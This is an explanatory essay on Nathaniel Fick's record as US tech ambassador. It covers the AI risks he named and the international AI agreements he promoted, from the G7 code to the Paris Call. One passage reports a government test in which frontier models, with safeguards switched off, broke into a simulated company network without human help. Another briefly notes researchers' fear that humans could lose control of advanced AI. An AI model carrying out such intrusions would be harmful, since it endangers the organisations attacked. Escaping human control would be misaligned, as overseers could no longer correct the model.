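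### Which risks worried him most

The near-term AI risk that most "animated" Fick was disinformation, especially fake content that would "flood the zone" in politics. He expected AI to make it harder than ever to tell truth from fiction in the 2024 presidential election, with "huge corrosive effects". But he said he worried much more deeply about lethal uses of AI, listing autonomous weapons, biotechnology and "to some extent cybersecurity".

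He was about two years early on elections. Fakes circulated in 2024, including a robocall that imitated President Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary, but paid political advertising made almost no use of AI. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (Nieman Lab, November 2026) reports that spending on AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which implies roughly $60,000 or less in 2024. Some of the 2026 ads only used AI in place of stock footage, but others were deepfakes, including an invented monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas.

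Most of this money came from American political groups, while Fick usually spoke of disinformation as something adversaries did. How much the ads changed anyone's vote is unknown. In written answers to the Senate committee, Fick recommended watermarks, labels and other ways of showing where content comes from, and admitted that making these work was "a significant technical challenge". The ads expose another weakness in this remedy, because labels need the cooperation of whoever makes the fake. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI by 11 October, and that more than 70% of them did not disclose it.

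Cybersecurity was the field Fick knew best, but he listed it last among his deeper worries, and with a qualification. Of those worries, it now has the strongest evidence. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on attempts by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra to break into its hardest simulated company network. Both succeeded without human help in every run they completed, and the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But developers cannot enforce safeguards on open-weight models, so if those models stay only months behind, many more people could soon have something close to this ability.

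Fick was also hopeful about the same skill. He told the Hudson audience that writing better software was one of the uses of AI that excited him most, and that he looked forward to seeing "the bug rate go way down", MeriTalk reported. A model that can find a flaw can help fix it or exploit it, so his hope and his fear could both come true. Which matters more will depend largely on whether defenders install the fixes before attackers find the flaws.

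On autonomous weapons, Fick told the Senate committee that any lethal system needs "a human in the loop", meaning a person must take part in the decision to use force. When Senator Robert Menendez asked how anyone would check compliance with such a rule or enforce it, particularly for nuclear weapons, Fick called it exactly the right question and referred him to colleagues.

Military thinking has since moved away from his position. One speaker at the Aspen forum expected the human in the loop to become a human "on the loop", who sets the machine's mission and criteria in advance. Anthropic, one of the four developers Fick trusted, asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude models for autonomous weapons. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and a court case followed (The Next Web, October 2026). The refusal leaves the Pentagon free to remove people from these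 decisions, though it does not prove that the Pentagon plans to do so.

His warning about biotechnology is the hardest to check because, although a single attack would prove him right, a few years without one would be little evidence that he was wrong.

### Extreme forecasts and human extinction

All the dangers on Fick's list involve people using AI to hurt other people. Many AI researchers also fear that humans could lose control of advanced systems, and some think this could end in human extinction. Fick's view of that risk is hard to establish.

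At least one interviewer, from Foreign Policy, told Fick that the people building AI had warned it could end humanity, and asked how the United States could even begin to regulate it. The magazine released the interview as a podcast, *Why America Has a New Tech Ambassador* (2023), on 10 November. His answer is on video and audio, but no transcript seems to be public. At the Senate hearing five days later, nobody asked about extinction or loss of control, and he did not bring them up.

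The closest thing to a written answer from Fick came on the podcast Tools and Weapons in January 2024. Brad Smith said that predictions about AI ranged from saving the planet to "this is going to kill us all", and asked what people were getting wrong. Fick replied with a rule he applied to life in general, that good and bad days are both less extreme than they feel. He would "shave off the highs and the lows" from what champions and critics say about any technology. He thought that doing this, and following his advice to discount people whose claims serve their own interests, would make the conversation more reasonable.

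This is sensible advice about hype but a poor way to judge a forecast. A prediction does not become more likely because it lies between two others, and a small chance of an enormous loss can still deserve a lot of attention. His own comparison with 1945 shows the problem. Someone who dismissed the most dire descriptions of nuclear weapons that year would have had a less accurate picture of them.

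The rule about self-interest is also harder to apply than Fick made it sound. When the head of an AI company warns that the technology could kill everyone, the warning may be a way to advertise how powerful the product is, or it may be an honest admission that hurts the business. Fick did not say how to tell the two apart. He gave this advice to the president of Microsoft, who had a large financial interest of his own.

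In November 2025, an audience member at Dartmouth raised AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Fick answered that he was "a little queasy" about the power of technology companies, according to The Dartmouth's *Former U.S. ambassador-at-large Nathaniel Fick ’99 praises America’s ‘successful innovation economy’* (2025). He said that political power in America comes with checks and balances, but "those same accountability measures just don't exist in the private economy". The printed answer is about who controls the companies and doesn't address whether they can control their models, though the student newspaper may have shortened it. His view of the industry was also less favorable than the one he gave at Hudson in 2023.

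## What international rules for AI did he work for, and what became of them?

Fick wanted international rules for AI to build on the voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust that seven leading American AI companies had given the White House on 21 July 2023. That November he told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that safety meant stopping models from returning the most dangerous results, security meant protecting the models from hackers, and trust meant helping people tell AI-generated content from other content.

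He planned to recruit companies in other countries and build the commitments into a code of conduct for the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. American diplomats would then widen support through the OECD, the UN and international summits, until the commitments became "the basis of codes and frameworks for governments".

Fick (2023), in *Statement for the Record*, gave three principles for this work. The United States should champion what technology can do for people, work with partners because no country can manage AI alone, and expect rivals to fill any space it leaves. When Senator John Barrasso asked whether light or heavy regulation was better for American leadership, Fick saw a role for "appropriate regulation of such powerful tech" but repeated that the health of the innovation economy must be the "North Star". He didn't say what should happen when regulation and innovation conflict.

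He had told the Defense Writers Group in April that governments already had plenty of separate AI efforts and that the hard part was harmonising them. He saw a trade-off between breadth and speed, which his method in effect addressed, since a handful of companies can agree quickly and governments can add legitimacy later. But when Senator Todd Young asked which countries would take part, Fick offered no format beyond using existing organisations.

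The rest of the administration did not always back his work abroad. Shortly before the hearing, the US Trade Representative had stopped backing rules at the World Trade Organization that would protect the flow of data across borders, a cause Fick was promoting. When Senator Chris Van Hollen asked whether anyone had consulted him, Fick answered, "I read about the decision in the press."

### Did voluntary commitments come fast enough?

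"Voluntary also equals speed," Fick told the senators, and on this he was right. The companies made their promises the month after he set his one-year deadline, and the G7 released its code on 30 October. The European Union's AI Act, proposed in April 2021, did not enter into force until August 2024, two months after his deadline.

But the structure that met the deadline had little power over anyone. A company could promise to test a model before release and still decide for itself what counted as passing. Fick called the commitments a first step and said President Biden wanted Congress to follow them with a law. Senator Ben Cardin asked in writing whether the G7 code would lead to anything more enforceable. Fick wrote back that domestic regulations might include enforceable measures and could inform the international talks. So enforcement in his plan depended on Congress, which passed no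 general AI law.

### The Political Declaration

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy predates the company commitments and came from a different part of the State Department. Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary for arms control, promoted it at a summit in The Hague in February 2023, according to IET's *Global summit calls for responsible use of AI in the military*. The Pentagon also did much of the work on it. Fick explained and defended the declaration to the Senate, but there is no public evidence that he drafted or negotiated it.

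Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, printed the full text with a commentary. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon official, had helped develop it. States that endorse the declaration accept ten measures, and the main ones are fairly practical:

- Armed forces should take steps such as legal reviews to keep their use of AI within international law.
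- Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of weapons and other high-consequence systems.
- Each system should have a well-defined use, and developers should test it rigorously for that use throughout its life.
- Operators should have enough training to understand a system's limits and to avoid trusting it blindly.
- Armed forces should be able to switch off a system that behaves in ways they did not intend.

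The declaration also covers far more than weapons: the same measures apply to software for payroll or promotions. It adds no legal obligations. Endorsing states promise to publish "appropriate information" about what they have done, but the required transparency is towards their own defence staff. Steene and Jenks say explicitly that outsiders need not be able to audit anything. A government could therefore ignore most of the declaration without anyone abroad being able to prove it.

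Fick made the declaration sound stricter than it is. He told Senator Robert Menendez that having a human in the loop was one of its foundational principles, but the text doesn't include it. The declaration calls for accountability through "a responsible human chain of command and control", and a weapon that picks its own targets after a commander launches it could meet that standard. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is also less strict than what Fick described.

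Menendez had been asking about nuclear weapons, and the declaration had become weaker on them. The February 2023 version called for human control over decisions to use them. American officials removed that sentence before the November version, presumably to make it easier for others to join. Biden and Xi Jinping did agree in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did so in direct talks.

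More states did endorse the declaration, which may have been the aim. Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 endorsements on 1 November 2023, and within two weeks there were 45, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, according to the South China Morning Post. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reports 54 endorsers by March 2024, when 161 participants from 60 countries met and planned three working groups. DefenseScoop (2024) reported close to 60 endorsers by late October 2024.

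Russia and China did not join the declaration. Israel and Ukraine were also missing from the early list of endorsers, and DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* suggested this was because both were using AI in wars at the time. If so, the declaration lacked the support of countries to which it was most relevant.

Critics such as Human Rights Watch want a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons, so voluntary good practice would not satisfy them. CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) was more favorable, calling the declaration a blueprint for a growing consensus while acknowledging that it was neither a binding treaty nor a detailed framework. That seems fair for 2024, when the declaration was still gaining endorsers and they were meeting.

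The United States does not appear to have withdrawn its endorsement, but it has stopped leading on the subject. At a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, about a third of the countries present agreed to a new declaration on governing AI in warfare, but the United States and China did not. Fick had hoped that American norms would isolate China. Waldersee reported in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* that some delegations hesitated to sign because of tension between the United States and Europe.

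### The G7 code and the argument with Europe

Fick's part in the G7 code is much better documented. POLITICO Tech's *Nathaniel Fick is America’s first tech ambassador. It’s a tricky job* reports that he was in Kyoto in October 2023 to finalise the agreement. The code was part of the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan had started that year as chair of the G7. Under its eleven principles, developers of advanced AI should, among other things, look for risks before and after releasing a model, report publicly on what it can and cannot do, protect it from theft and help users identify AI-generated content. All seven members and the European Union backed the code, which is not binding.

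In his written answers to the Senate, Fick called the code a significant diplomatic achievement and said that the American commitments had "directly inspired" its principles. Much of the code's wording may well have come from Washington, but the idea was not only American. In May 2023 the US-EU Trade and Technology Council, a forum for ministers from both sides, met in Luleå, Sweden. The journalist Mark Scott, who was there, said in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *A Recap of the US-EU Trade and Technology Council Meeting*, that the European Commission had written a two-page note on a voluntary code. Margrethe Vestager, its digital chief, handed the note to the US commerce secretary over lunch, and the plan was to present a joint code to the G7 in the autumn. This was seven weeks before the White House announced the company commitments.

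The two sides could agree on a voluntary code because it did not address their underlying disagreement. Politico reported in March 2024 that Fick and Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, had promoted rival approaches in Kyoto. She advocated the AI Act, a binding law with heavier duties for riskier uses of AI, while he argued for starting with voluntary commitments.

Fick told the senators that officials had drafted the Act before ChatGPT and that it was already out of date. He also thought that it would hinder police cooperation on facial recognition, and that companies in both America and Europe worried about their intellectual property. The week before the hearing, he had made his case against the Act to President Emmanuel Macron in France, arguing that continental Europe had largely "regulated itself out of the cloud services era" and should not do the same with AI.

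The point about timing was fair, but European lawmakers fixed the problem by including rules for general-purpose models, like the one behind ChatGPT, in the final Act. The Commission gained the power to fine the developers of these models in August 2026. Fick's history of the cloud is less convincing. Amazon started renting out computing power in 2006, and Europe's General Data Protection Regulation only took effect in 2018, when American companies already dominated the market. Europe had other rules before 2018, but it also had less venture capital and no single language, and he gave no evidence that regulation mattered more than these factors.

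The G7 code has lasted better than most of the agreements he worked on. In 2024 Japan formed a group of about fifty countries that support it, and in February 2025 the OECD opened a system for companies to report how they follow it. But the G7 has lost interest in safety. Tech Policy Press' *The G7 summit missed an opportunity for progress on global AI governance* describes a shift towards innovation and adoption that neglected shared risks such as the theft of model weights.

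The allies next quarreled over access to AI models. Days before the June 2026 summit in Évian, the United States imposed export controls that cut non-Americans off from Anthropic's most powerful models, Euronews (2026) reported. The controls even covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fick had supported export controls against adversaries, but these also applied to the allies he had wanted to build the technology with.

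The United States still rejects the European model. At a G20 meeting in North Carolina in September 2026, the Trump administration urged other countries to avoid it. According to Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, replied that the two sides often end up addressing the same safety concerns, though she has an obvious interest in saying so.

### Bletchley and the United Nations

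Two days after the G7 released its code, Britain opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Fick attended, though Harris led for the United States. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed a declaration recognising that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and they promised to work together to understand that risk. The declaration set no limits and had no legal force.

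China signed it too, and Cardin asked Fick whether Beijing should have been there. Fick answered in writing that Britain had chosen the guests, and that China's signature on a text about human rights and transparency helped align international norms with American interests. As with his norms for cyberspace, other governments can cite the text when they criticize Beijing, but the signature is unlikely to change how China uses AI on its own population.

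The later summits support what Fick said about breadth. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* counts 29 signatories at Bletchley, only 11 for the Seoul declaration in 2024, and more than 29 for the Paris declaration in February 2025. The Paris text, issued after Fick had left office, was very short and largely about access to AI. Britain refused to sign it, partly because it did too little on national security. The United States also refused, reportedly because it disliked the emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment, and Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris against "excessive regulation" (Hallam 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*).

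The broadest agreement of Fick's term was a resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted on 21 March 2024. The United States proposed it, and more than 120 countries co-sponsored it, including China. It encourages governments to make AI safe and trustworthy, to respect human rights in its use and to help poorer countries benefit from it. The Assembly adopted it without a vote, which was possible partly because it isn't binding and leaves out military AI. Fick had said on the podcast Tools and Weapons that work in such bodies was a priority for the year, but Ambassador Linda Thomas-Greenfield's mission in New York led the negotiations.

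The resolution still stands, and the UN has gone further without American leadership. In July 2026 it held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) calls it the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 member states. The next session is due in New York in May 2027. The Trump administration has said it rejects any attempt by international bodies to govern AI centrally.

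### Guidance, a treaty and a fund

In July 2024 the State Department published a risk management profile for AI and human rights. It adapts a general method for managing AI risks, written by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, to problems such as surveillance and discrimination. Governments and companies can choose to use it without signing anything, so it has no list of members. The digital freedom office in Fick's bureau was the natural office to promote it until the 2025 cuts. The profile is now in an archive of the department's old website.

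The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, produced the one treaty on the list. The United States signed it on 5 September 2024, alongside Britain and the EU. Countries that ratify it must ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, calls it the first binding international treaty on AI but expects its exemptions for most private sector activity to limit its effect. American negotiators had pressed for flexibility in how the treaty treats companies. No public record shows that Fick played a leading part in this treaty. It cannot take effect in the United States without ratification, and there is no sign that Trump wants to ratify it.

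Fick was probably closer to the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, which Blinken announced at the UN in September 2024. The State Department, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI together committed more than $100 million to give developing countries computing power, training and better local data. The partnership was a funding pledge and set no rules. There has been little public sign of it since the 2025 aid freeze, although some of the companies' own programmes may have continued.

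### Did the rules suit the companies, and did they miss the point?

Hendrix pointed out that Biden's early White House meeting on AI included company executives but not their critics. Fick answered such complaints with his usual case for working with companies, and said that civil society also took part at every stage. But he told the Senate that a voluntary promise "does not constrain innovation". If that is true of every promise on the list, the companies gave up very little. Developers that dislike the terms can also stay out, and Fick feared those developers most.

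The best reply is that a public promise can be used against a company that breaks it. Journalists can check whether the company keeps it, and American consumer protection law lets the government pursue firms that deceive the public about what they do. But a promise is still much weaker than a law, and Fick's own plan assumed that laws would follow.

Another complaint is that the West wrote rules while China built infrastructure. Fick came close to admitting this in his written answers. He wrote that China wins support in developing countries by offering access to AI, and that "the simple promise of development-oriented AI can attract support", even when the details are vague. His bureau, meanwhile, expected to spend at least $7.5 million over five years promoting the responsible use and governance of AI around the world.

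He was also trying to build infrastructure. He told Senator Tim Kaine about a project with Australia to lay trusted undersea cables to Pacific island countries. Data centres in Australia could follow, so that island governments could move their records to the cloud, with good cybersecurity, and keep working in a crisis. He called the project a template for other regions. The Trump administration has kept this part of the approach. In July 2025 it started a programme to export complete packages of American chips, models and software. In November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026).

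### The Paris Call

The Trump administration quickly dropped the other half. On the day Fick left office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which Fick had presented to the Senate as the natural next step after the company commitments.

Other governments have since tried to continue without Washington. On 9 November 2026 Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which cites the Hiroshima process as part of its groundwork. Its signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) classes the text as a diplomatic statement, so it is no more binding than the 2023 agreements.

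Only six countries signed the Paris Call: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion, but neither the United States nor China signed. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Of the seven companies in the White House announcement of July 2023, only those three signed; Google and Meta were among those that did not. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the call lacks enforcement power.
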